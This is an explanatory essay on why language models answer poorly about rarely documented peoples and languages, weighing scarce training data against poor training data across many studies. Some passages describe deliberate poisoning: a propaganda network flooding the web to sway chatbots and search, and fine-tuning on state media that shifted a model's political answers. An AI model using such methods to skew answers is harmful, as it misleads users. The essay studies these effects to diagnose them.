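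A newer test is more favorable to chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which counted as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-aligned sites at about the same rate, so avoiding bad sources doesn't seem to explain the chatbots' advantage. The chatbots sometimes questioned a source's credibility, which the assumption of a fixed *w* leaves out.

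This ability varies between products. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search results did. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled it, or there may have been few good sources on the claims it got wrong.

NPR also reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few. The data void explanation predicts this pattern. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once it has trained on them. If so, training data still matters with retrieval, since a model that has learned that a claim is false is presumably more likely to reject it when a search returns it.

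### How a data void joins the two causes

In a data void, scarcity leads to poor material because there are so few good documents about a topic that even a modest number of bad ones make up most of what a search finds. This is group D in the table.

Small voids take few documents to fill. Group D has 40 good documents and 60 bad ones, so adding 500 good documents would bring the good share to 90%. Group C would need 50,000 to reach the same share. Each new Wikipedia article, local news story or fact-check could therefore help a little-known people much more than a famous one.

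Small topics are just as easy to spoil. Publishing 800 false documents about group B would cut the share of good documents about it from 90% to 10%. The same drop for group A would take 80,000. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes about 20,000 articles every two days, a rate at which 800 would take less than two hours. With ordinary search, accuracy for group B would fall from 0.84 to 0.12, well below the 0.26 without search.

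A real search engine doesn't return documents in proportion to their numbers. A good ranking would put the 90 accurate documents first and largely defeat the attack. But Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, reports that the network also works to raise its position in search results. The evidence from Ukraine is about false news stories, whereas a people like the Berom is more often neglected than targeted by a campaign. Still, a few travel blogs that copied the same mistake about yams could have the same effect on a search.

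### Retrieval and incidental mentions

Looking up facts about a group shouldn't improve the answer to a request that only mentions the group. Suppose a chatbot looks up the Berom before writing the program for their savings cooperative. Knowing that they grow acha won't help it write code that checks account numbers. If the program is worse because the chatbot associates the name "Berom" with carelessly written documents, that association should still affect the program after the search, because the request still contains the name.

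The retrieved text might have an effect for other reasons. A well-written encyclopedia article could make the prompt look more like the start of a careful document, while a page of insults about the group could make it look less like one. A guide to secure programming would probably improve the code whichever group the request named.

The studies above tested questions of fact, so this remains a prediction. One could check it by asking for the same program with no added text, with an accurate article about the group, and with an equally good article about something else. If only the article about the group improved the code, ignorance about the group must have mattered after all. If both articles helped equally, the quality of the writing would be the more likely reason.

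## Does the language of the question matter?

A tester can also ask a model the same question in several languages. The model and the fact stay the same, but different training documents matter. Suppose a model names the Berom's staple crop correctly in English but wrongly in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. It may have learned from more English pages than Hausa ones, or the English pages may have been better.

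If scarcity explains such mistakes, answers should be more accurate in languages with more text about the topic. If poor material explains them, accuracy should depend on the quality of that text, and answers could be worse in a language with thousands of careless pages than in one with a few dozen good ones. Real results will fit these predictions less neatly, because models carry some facts over from one language to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. This reduces the effect of scarcity, since someone who asks in Hausa can benefit from what the model learned in English.

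### Much or little text, good or poor

The illustrative formula also works for languages if *N* and *q* describe the documents about a topic in one language. Transfer from other languages is then part of the fallback, because the model uses it when it has learned little in the language of the question. Suppose transfer raises the fallback's accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5, and *k* is still 1,000. If "much" text means 10,000 documents and "little" means 100, and the share of good documents is 0.9 or 0.4, accuracy is as follows.

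| | Mostly good text | Mostly poor text |
|---|---|---|
| Much text | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Little text | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Both explanations predict better answers in a language with a lot of good text than in one with a small amount of poor text, so comparing those two can't separate the explanations. It is more informative to compare a language that has a lot of poor text with one that has a small amount of good text. If only quantity mattered, the language with a lot of poor text would do far better. In the table it does worst of all, because its own bad documents outweigh the better knowledge the model could have carried over from other languages.

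This reversal depends on transfer. With the original fallback of 0.2, the language with much poor text does better, just as group C did better than group B. So if that language does worse, that is strong evidence that quality matters, but a better result doesn't rule out an effect of quality.

A model may also be weaker in Hausa whatever the subject. To check this, a tester can ask it questions about an unrelated subject, such as chemistry, in both languages. Suppose the model answers 70% of the questions about the Berom correctly in English and 50% in Hausa. If it answers 80% of the chemistry questions correctly in English and 60% in Hausa, the 20-point gap probably has nothing to do with the Berom. If it answers 80% and 78% of them correctly, most of the gap is specific to questions about the Berom.

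Each question also needs several attempts. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), answers vary significantly more from one run to the next in languages with fewer resources, so a single wrong answer in Hausa may be due to chance.

### How well models carry facts between languages

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer between languages with 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. German Wikipedia, for instance, had an article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters, while the other 11 editions had none. The researchers asked every question in all 12 languages and gave the models no documents to consult.

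GPT-4o had the highest transfer score. When it knew a fact in the original language, it gave the right answer 67.0% of the time across the languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0%, and OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, scored 17.2%. All of these models are now old.

Transfer worked much better between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet, though the perfect score comes from at most 16 questions. Model size mattered less. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, transfer improved up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 percentage points. The largest models improved mainly by knowing more facts in the original language.

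When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. The hint contained no part of the answer, so the model must already have learned some of the facts it had failed to recall.

Goldman and colleagues used missing Wikipedia articles as a sign of scarce text, while Liu and colleagues counted documents in their study of OLMo-7B. In languages with a different script from English, such as Greek and Korean, the number of documents predicted fairly well whether the model would know a fact. The best rule based on these counts was right for 72% to 84% of facts in those languages, but for only 60% to 64% in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model knew many facts from English that were rare in those four languages. The counts are also less exact there, since names such as "France"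 and "Paris" look the same in English and French, but Liu and colleagues' checks suggest that this didn't affect the main findings.

Newer models still answer unevenly across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. Training after pretraining can also change how consistent a model's answers are. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tried several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method raised accuracy most on questions like those in training, but a different one made answers most consistent. A gap between languages therefore can't come only from the pretraining corpus.

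### Removing the Persian text about a subject

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested scarcity and transfer together by changing a model's training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, they took a small English model with 572 million parameters and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. For each fact, the model had to choose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones.

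| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None (English model only) | 26.0% |
| Full text | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names a subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text, chosen at random | 47.2% |

The last row is the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked when they deleted documents from C4. Deleting unrelated text did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% must come from removing the sentences about the subjects. As in the earlier experiment, the drop also suggests that the deleted text was mostly sound.

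Transfer from English to Persian helped very little. When its training included no Persian sentences about the subjects, the model scored only 6.4 points higher than the English model, which had never trained on Persian. There was almost no benefit for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text. When the model had learned a fact in English and the subject had between 100,000 and 10 million English mentions, it answered correctly in Persian about half the time. Transfer therefore seems to help much more with famous subjects than with a people like the Berom, whom English pages rarely mention.

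These figures may underestimate today's models, which are much larger. English and Persian also use different scripts, and Goldman and colleagues' results suggest that this makes transfer harder.

### When the languages disagree

If there is too little training data about a group in one language, data in another language might fill the gap. Poor data can instead lead to pages in one language contradicting false claims made in another. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Where's Waldo?*, but with documents in the prompt rather than in the training data.

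In one study, eight models received two Wikipedia articles about the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Every question was about a fact too recent for the model to have learned in training. When only the non-English article contained the fact, the closed commercial models answered about equally well in both languages. Three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points better when the question was in the language of the article that had the answer.

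The researchers then changed the English articles to contradict the others. Now the answers strongly followed the article in the language of the question, so the same question asked in Korean and in English would often get different accounts.

If training data works the same way, text in other languages can partly make up for missing Hausa text about the Berom, but it can do little to correct a false claim that is common in Hausa. Someone who asked in Hausa would usually get that claim. The experiment can't confirm this, because reading an article in a prompt is very different from learning from millions of documents.

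### State media in the training data

Research on government-controlled media tests whether poor training material in one language affects a model's answers in that language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in a training corpus, trained a model on more of it, and compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English.

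To trace the material, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, for documents that shared five-word sequences with news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news websites. A filter that blocked those sites would therefore miss most of the material.

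Commercial models had probably trained on state-media text. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, additional training on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese media or general Chinese web text had a smaller effect, so the type of text mattered, not just the amount. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, which shows that political slant can transfer between languages as facts can.

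Nine people compared the commercial models' answers to the same question in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. UC San Diego reports that the rate was no different from chance on questions that weren't about China. This rules out the explanation that the models are more positive about everything in Chinese.

Too little training data is a poor explanation for these results, since there is an enormous amount of Chinese text about Chinese politics. The experiments show that the slant of a language's documents affects the answers. They don't show which language gives more accurate answers, because a favorable answer isn't necessarily false and English pages about China are slanted too.

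Even when training data is abundant, critical text may be scarce. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* points out that a government that bans critical reporting also leaves less of it for models to learn from. The extra training shows that adding state news is enough to change a model's answers. Measuring the effect of the missing articles would require adding critical ones instead.

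Developers can also cause a model's answers to differ between languages. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require companies in China to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model's answers may reflect these rules as much as its training data. American models are better for this comparison, although fine-tuning could still affect them differently in each language. Fine-tuning can't explain the result with Llama, because the researchers changed only the training text.

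Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favorably in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference. This result is only a correlation, but the Chinese experiments make it more believable. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a related concern about Russian. Its developers filtered Russian text on certain topics because it mostly gives the official view, since Russian law suppresses others.

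### Why small languages often have both problems

In small languages, text is often both scarce and poor. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora, each containing one language's text from one of five web datasets. Volunteers read up to 100 lines from each corpus and marked whether the text was real language, in the right language and, where relevant, correctly translated. In 87 of the corpora, less than half the text was usable, and in 15 none of it was. The volunteers were told to be lenient, so the real quality may have been lower.

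Some corpora were labeled with the wrong language. Much of the text labeled Shona in a dataset called mC4 was Kinyarwanda, another African language. In all five datasets, languages with less text tended to have worse text, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.66.

Dataset-wide averages hid the lower quality of the text in smaller languages. In mC4, about 93% of sentences were usable when each language counted in proportion to its size, but the figure fell to 72% when every language counted equally.

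Filtering out poor text can leave too little text to train on. In CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, a better language detector raised the share of sentences labeled Lingala that were actually in Lingala from 8% to 80%. But it also removed half the correct sentences from a Lingala corpus that started with only about 22,000 sentences.

The audit is five years old, and its percentages don't apply to newer datasets such as FineWeb-2, where Oji and colleagues got their Persian text. The volunteers also didn't check whether the text was true, so a fluent Hausa page that wrongly said the Berom's staple was yam would have passed.

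Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that machine translation is another reason why small languages have poor text. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages by meaning. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Sentences that appeared in at least eight languages had worse translations than those in only two, with average estimated quality scores of 68.3 and 74.5. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of these translations.

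Much of the source material was poor before anyone translated it. When the researchers looked up a sample of the most widely translated sentences, most came from low-quality articles on topics like tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money. Such pages make a language's corpus bigger without adding any information about the people who speak it. They would also make a model's answers worse on unrelated questions, which is another reason to include the control.

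Machine translation can also make comparing answers across languages less reliable. If a website translates one mistaken English article about the Berom into 20 languages, a model may make the same mistake in all of them. A tester might then take the agreement as a sign that the training text was accurate.

The web pages Thompson and colleagues studied date from 2017 to early 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Machine translation has improved since then, so newer translated pages are probably more fluent. But they have also become easier to produce in bulk, and many of the old ones are surely still online.

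Wikipedia, usually one of the better sources, has the same problem in some small languages. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic edition when he began managing it about four years earlier. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the Inuktitut edition's pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

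These estimates are from 2025, and editors may have corrected some of the pages since. The problem is serious because Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a language with few speakers. Wehr's deletions left even less Greenlandic text, but what remained was presumably better. Models trained on older copies of Greenlandic Wikipedia may have learned from the pages he removed.

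### Which comparisons fall in the informative cells

Most studies of transfer don't clearly belong in any of the four cells, because nobody graded the quality of the text in each language. The comparison of Chinese and English answers belongs in the cell for large amounts of poor text, if slanted text counts as poor. But it measures how favorable the answers are, and the table is about accuracy.

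Kreutzer and colleagues found other languages with a lot of poor text. The Javanese and Tagalog corpora in CCAligned each had more than a million sentences, but only 5% and 13% of the sampled text was usable. Nobody tested how these corpora affected a model's knowledge of facts, but Kreutzer and colleagues did compare the audited text in 21 languages with the performance of a translation model trained on similar data. For translation into English, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of usable text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the amount of usable text. This suggests that both quantity and quality matter, but with only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

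Oji and colleagues' experiment gives an example of text that is good but scarce. Their English model had learned mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational quality. Half of the Persian-related subjects, such as Persian historical figures, appeared in it 284 times or fewer, while the median for globally famous subjects was about 196,000. When tested in English, the model trained without the Persian sentences about the subjects correctly answered 21.1% of the questions about Persian-related subjects and 60.6% of those about famous ones. Guessing would give 20%. Nobody checked the individual pages, but the result suggests that good text doesn't help a small model much when there is so little of it.

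In the same experiment, Oji and colleagues also simulated having plenty of poor text by replacing the deleted Persian sentences with neutral ones that named the subjects but contained none of the tested facts. Accuracy in Persian was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when the subjects never appeared. Uninformative mentions seem to have been slightly worse than none, perhaps because they weakened what the model had learned in English or because they were repetitive. However, the difference is only 22 questions out of 500, and the added sentences were uninformative, not false.

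None of these studies asked the same factual questions in one language with much poor text and another with little good text.

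## How studies confuse the two, and designs that separate them

Suppose a study compares only groups A and D from the earlier tables. A has many documents, mostly good, and D has few, mostly poor. With the original small model, A gets 84% of factual questions right and D gets 22%, a gap of 62 points. Cutting A's documents to D's number without changing their quality would lower A's score by 57 points. Keeping all 10,000 of A's documents but making them as poor as D's would lower it by 45. These two losses add up to 102 points, far more than the 62-point gap.

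The two effects overlap because a model that learns little from a group's documents also learns few of their mistakes. How much of the gap each cause explains therefore depends on the order of the calculation. If the calculation first reduces the number of A's documents, scarcity accounts for 57 points and poor quality for the remaining 5. If it first lowers their quality, poor quality accounts for 45 points and scarcity for about 16. There is no basis in the formula for choosing one order over the other. A researcher who has only the scores for A and D can tell even less about the causes, because scarcity alone would produce almost the same gap.

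Many real comparisons are probably like this one. Kreutzer and colleagues found that languages with less web text also tended to have lower-quality text, and the same may well be true of peoples and places with less text written about them.

### Rare names that looked like disliked names

A well-documented confusion of the two causes comes from research on word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear nearby in a corpus, so "doctor" and "nurse" end up with similar lists. Social scientists use embeddings to measure how a body of text portrays a group. The most prominent method, the word embedding association test, takes names typical of white Americans (*A*) and of Black Americans (*B*) and compares them with pleasant and unpleasant words. For each of those words, *w*, it calculates:

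*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*

The bias score is the sum of *s* over the pleasant words minus its sum over the unpleasant ones. A high score means the white names are closer to the pleasant words, which looks like evidence that the corpus portrays Black people badly. The test therefore seems to measure something like data quality, regardless of quantity.

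Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, applied the test to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one model on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. They then compared each area's score with five measures of racial animus, using different controls.

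| Measure of animus | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Each figure is the change in the measure, in standard deviations, when the bias score rises by one standard deviation. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region. All the figures in the first two columns are statistically significant. A researcher could easily have stopped at these results, although three of the five correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected, with less bias in the tweets where racial resentment was higher.

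The last column controls for the share of typically Black names among the test's names in each area's tweets. None of its figures are significant, and van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five correlations. Their conclusion is convincing for implicit bias, where the figure fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but less so for segregation, where the figure is the same as with the standard controls and only its significance changed.

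Name frequency probably matters because people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. A rare name can therefore end up near negative words even if nobody writes anything bad about the people who have it. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so the test found bias there. The tweets may still have been hostile, but this test couldn't show whether they were.

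### Changing a word's frequency and nothing else

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of word frequency directly in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They shuffled all 1.2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia into random order, which destroyed the meaning but left every word as common as before. If embeddings recorded only meaning, any two words should then have been about equally similar. Instead, frequent words came out similar to one another, and similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings they tried.

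They then went back to the real sentences and changed how often one word appeared. Wikipedia had about 12 million uses of "he". They deleted random sentences containing it until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 uses were left, and scored about 4,400 other words by how much closer each was to "she" than to "he". Because the deletions were random, they didn't change how Wikipedia described men. But with one method, GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess" once "he" was rare enough, while "lioness" tended to score as male. The other two methods produced different distortions. Changing the frequency of "European" similarly distorted a comparison with "African".

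These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. Both studies used static embeddings, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, whereas a current language model computes a new representation of "Berom" in every sentence. Users also see the model's answers, not the distances between its words. Van Loon and colleagues cite earlier research in which embedding scores had no meaningful correlation with bias in the programs that used the embeddings. The two studies are therefore poor evidence that a rare name would make a chatbot write worse code, but they are a good reason to check word frequency before blaming the content of the text, especially since the standard controls didn't solve the problem.

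### Proxies for representation

The opposite mistake is to measure quantity, or a proxy for it, and ignore quality. Researchers who can't see a model's training data often use a country's wealth or internet access as the proxy.

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate what people in 125 countries believe about others' willingness to give up 1% of their income to fight climate change, then compared the estimates with survey data. The models made smaller errors for countries with more internet users and a higher GDP per person, which the researchers attributed to unequal representation in the training data. But a country with few people online probably has fewer web pages about it, and outsiders probably wrote a larger share of them. Internet access could therefore be a proxy for both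 *N* and *q*. It also explained only 8% to 24% of the variation in errors, depending on the model.

Another of their results casts doubt on both explanations. When the prompt contained detailed statistics for each country, swapping the countries' names changed the average error by less than one percentage point. With those prompts, at least, the models hardly used anything they had learned about a country by name. Powdthavee and Geiger also fitted ordinary regressions, which don't use web text, to the survey data. If the regressions also did worse in less connected countries, those countries may just be harder to predict.

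*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) has a similar problem. Models simulated the populations of countries with more internet use and higher innovation rankings more accurately, but such countries could have more text, better text or both. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* inferred the likely geographic distribution of the training data from how well the models predicted each population's posts, because the data's actual origins weren't known. With this method, a place with plenty of unrepresentative text would look the same as a place with very little text.

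Researchers can also choose terms that assume an explanation before it has been tested. Badhe and colleagues discuss cultural gaps as part of "long-tail knowledge", a name that implies rarity. They give the example of BLEnD, a test in which models did well on American culture and worse on Ethiopian culture when the questions were in Amharic. That comparison changes both the culture and the language, and by itself it doesn't show whether the relevant documents were scarce or poor.

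*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for invented answers, lists missing knowledge and noisy training data as separate sources of error. But it doesn't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If a model learned from a thousand mistaken pages that the Berom's staple food is yam, repeating that claim would not count as a hallucination. A model could therefore have a low hallucination rate even if much of its training data was poor.

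### How quality filters turn one cause into the other

Filtering can also hide the original cause. Suppose the web has 10,000 documents about group C, of which 4,000 are good. A strict filter removes all 6,000 poor documents, but also 98% of the good ones because their style is similar to that of the poor ones. A model trained on the 80 good documents left answers 26% of factual questions correctly, the same as for group B. Someone who examined only the filtered corpus would blame scarcity and might recommend collecting more web pages, most of which the same filter would remove.

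In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages real filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify the creators' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five of the filters score a page by how closely it resembles reference text such as Wikipedia.

These scores depended heavily on topic. One filter copied the method OpenAI used for GPT-3. Using it to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would keep 37% of game developers' pages. These figures don't measure whether home inspectors write accurately about houses, because resembling Wikipedia is a different kind of quality from *q*.

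Four other filters check whether a page is in English, and they gave low scores to many pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained other languages, but the filters also misclassified the names of people, products and places as foreign text. An accurate English page about the Berom, full of Nigerian names, might be removed for the same reason.

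Any one filter may still have little effect on a region. A set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, leaving Eastern Asia with about 7% fewer pages than it would have at Northern Europe's rate. In the formula, that difference would barely affect accuracy. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its filter scores, so these filters probably don't explain why models do worse on poorer countries. But the researchers tested each filter separately, and developers usually apply several in a row.

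### Measuring both quantity and quality in an open corpus

The most direct way to separate the causes is to count a group's documents in an open corpus, grade the quality of a sample, and compare both results with the answers of a model trained on that corpus. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) took the first two steps for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, across 12 open corpora.

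A classifier labeled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language in most of the corpora. In FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered subset of FineWeb, the figure was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share. So a strict filter can have a far larger effect than the regional differences in *AboutMe* suggest. Three native speakers then read a sample of texts from C4, and more than a quarter of its texts in African American Language may be inappropriate for a model to imitate.

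The study also shows how both measurements can be misleading. The readers found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the other texts in this highest group were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The counts for C4 may therefore be more than twice as high as they should be.

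The readers agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They hardly agreed on whether a text was appropriate (0.19) or stereotyped (−0.02), so the finding that more than a quarter were inappropriate depends a lot on who was reading. The study also treated quality as authenticity, and an authentic text can still be factually wrong. Graders who check facts against a reliable source would probably agree more often. Deas and colleagues didn't test how the texts affected a model's answers.

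Even perfect measurements would not be enough to separate the two explanations if nearly every group with few documents also had poor ones. The results would depend on a handful of exceptions, such as groups with few but good documents. Researchers should look for these exceptions deliberately, because a random sample may contain almost none.

### Comparing equally rare groups

Valentini and colleagues suggest comparing words that are about equally common, so that frequency doesn't distort bias scores. A tester could apply the same idea to language models by comparing questions about the Berom with questions about another people covered by as many relevant documents, but more careful ones. To test requests that mention a group only in passing, the tester could ask for the same savings program twice, once for a Berom cooperative and once for a cooperative in an equally obscure town that people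 rarely write about carelessly. The DeepSeek study lacked this control. If the program for the Berom cooperative were worse, a rare name alone could not explain it.

This design is weak for rare groups and small models. In the illustrative formula, groups B and D are equally rare, and their scores differ by less than 5 points with the smaller model. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a tester would need about 1,400 questions on each group to detect that gap. With the larger model, the gap grows to 25 points, and the tester would need only about 60 questions on each group.

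Researchers can also easily match groups on the wrong count. Two peoples' names may appear equally often in the training data even though it has documents about only one people's crops. And matching can hide a real effect of hostility. If hostility discourages people from writing about a group or drives its members off a website, the group appears less often in the data. Controlling for frequency then removes part of the harm the researcher wanted to measure.

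### Building the corpus on purpose

An experiment could avoid these problems by training models on text in which *N* and *q* vary independently. Existing experiments mostly change one at a time. For example, Oji and colleagues deleted Persian sentences about their subjects, and Krestnikov changed the share of false solutions to math problems. No published experiment seems to have varied both for documents about groups.

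Researchers could invent several dozen peoples, write documents about their crops and customs, and randomly assign each people to group A, B, C or D. They could add unrelated text to keep every corpus the same size. Since the peoples don't exist, the model couldn't have learned about them elsewhere, and random assignment would prevent their names from explaining the results. Half of the peoples with poor documents should have documents that repeat one false claim, and the other half should have documents whose errors contradict each other. Some documents could also contain secure or insecure programs that mention a people's name, to test the effect of incidental mentions.

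The embedding experiments suggest precautions for deleting or copying documents. Randomly deleting documents lowers *N* without changing *q* much, as when Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences containing "he". But some of those sentences also contained "she", whose frequency fell by about 7%. Deleting documents about one people could likewise remove information about its neighbors. The researchers also copied sentences to make words more common, but copying documents is a poor substitute for adding new ones because copies add no facts.

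The results might also not apply outside the experiment, because affordable models are small and invented peoples have no well-known related groups whose customs a model could fall back on. The experiment would show what effect each cause can have, but not how much each contributes to worse answers about the Berom, because that depends on the real documents about them.

### Examining the errors

A tester who can't see the training data can still repeat a question and compare the wrong answers. Getting the same one each time suggests that the model learned a falsehood, while varied answers suggest guessing. But other patterns are possible, as these made-up answers to the crop question show.

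| What the model learned from | Answers to repeated questions | Answer about an invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, with no obvious guess | Rice, maize, millet | Rice, maize, millet |
| Almost nothing, with one obvious guess | Rice every time | Rice every time |
| Many pages with the same mistake | Yam every time | Something else |
| Many pages with different mistakes | Yam, cassava, millet | Something else |

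Poor data can therefore cause varied mistakes, and scarce data can cause stable ones. Asking the same question about an invented people helps identify stable mistakes caused by scarcity. If the model answers "rice" for them too, "rice" is probably its default answer when it lacks data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how stable errors are in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. After each wrong answer to a trivia or science question, they collected 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. One would expect this if larger models learned more rare facts but kept repeating common falsehoods.

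It isn't proof, because larger models may also guess more consistently, which would turn some varied errors into stable ones. Tan and colleagues say the causes need more research and could include fine-tuning. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If most of these errors came from falsehoods that are common on the web, we would expect more overlap. Llama is five times as large, so it may have known more of the answers, but many stable errors are probably specific to one model.

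Users get little warning of these errors. A method that judges confidence by how much repeated answers vary was good at spotting errors that changed from one answer to the next, but overall no better than chance at spotting errors that the model repeated consistently. A confident tone doesn't help testers much either, because models often state guesses without hedging.

Rephrasing the question seems at first to give the opposite diagnosis. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions in up to 30 wordings. If any wording produced the right answer, they concluded that the model had the knowledge but used it inconsistently. If every wording produced a wrong answer stated without doubt, they called the error a confabulation and suggested that the knowledge was missing or out of reach. On this view, a mistake that persists across wordings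 points to too little training data.

The two tests measure different things. A model that answers "rice", "maize" and "millet" to three wordings of a question gives a different wrong answer each time, while a model that answers "yam" to all three repeats the same one. Both would count as confabulating, so testers should record which wrong answer the model gives as well as whether it ever gives the right one. About ten wordings may be enough, since the researchers' labels were fairly stable by then.

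### Errors that several models share

When several models trained on much of the same web make the same mistake, a false claim in their training data is a plausible cause. Shared mistakes are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

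Agreement was even higher in a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the researchers describe these errors as shared misconceptions. As a result, a majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

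But poor training data doesn't seem to explain most of the hardest questions. Two required a document that the prompt didn't include, and one concerned a court ruling that was too recent for the models to have learned. On two others, the right option was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more specific one. One option in another question mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)". Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement between accurate models in the larger study, since two models that give the right answer would both be marked wrong.

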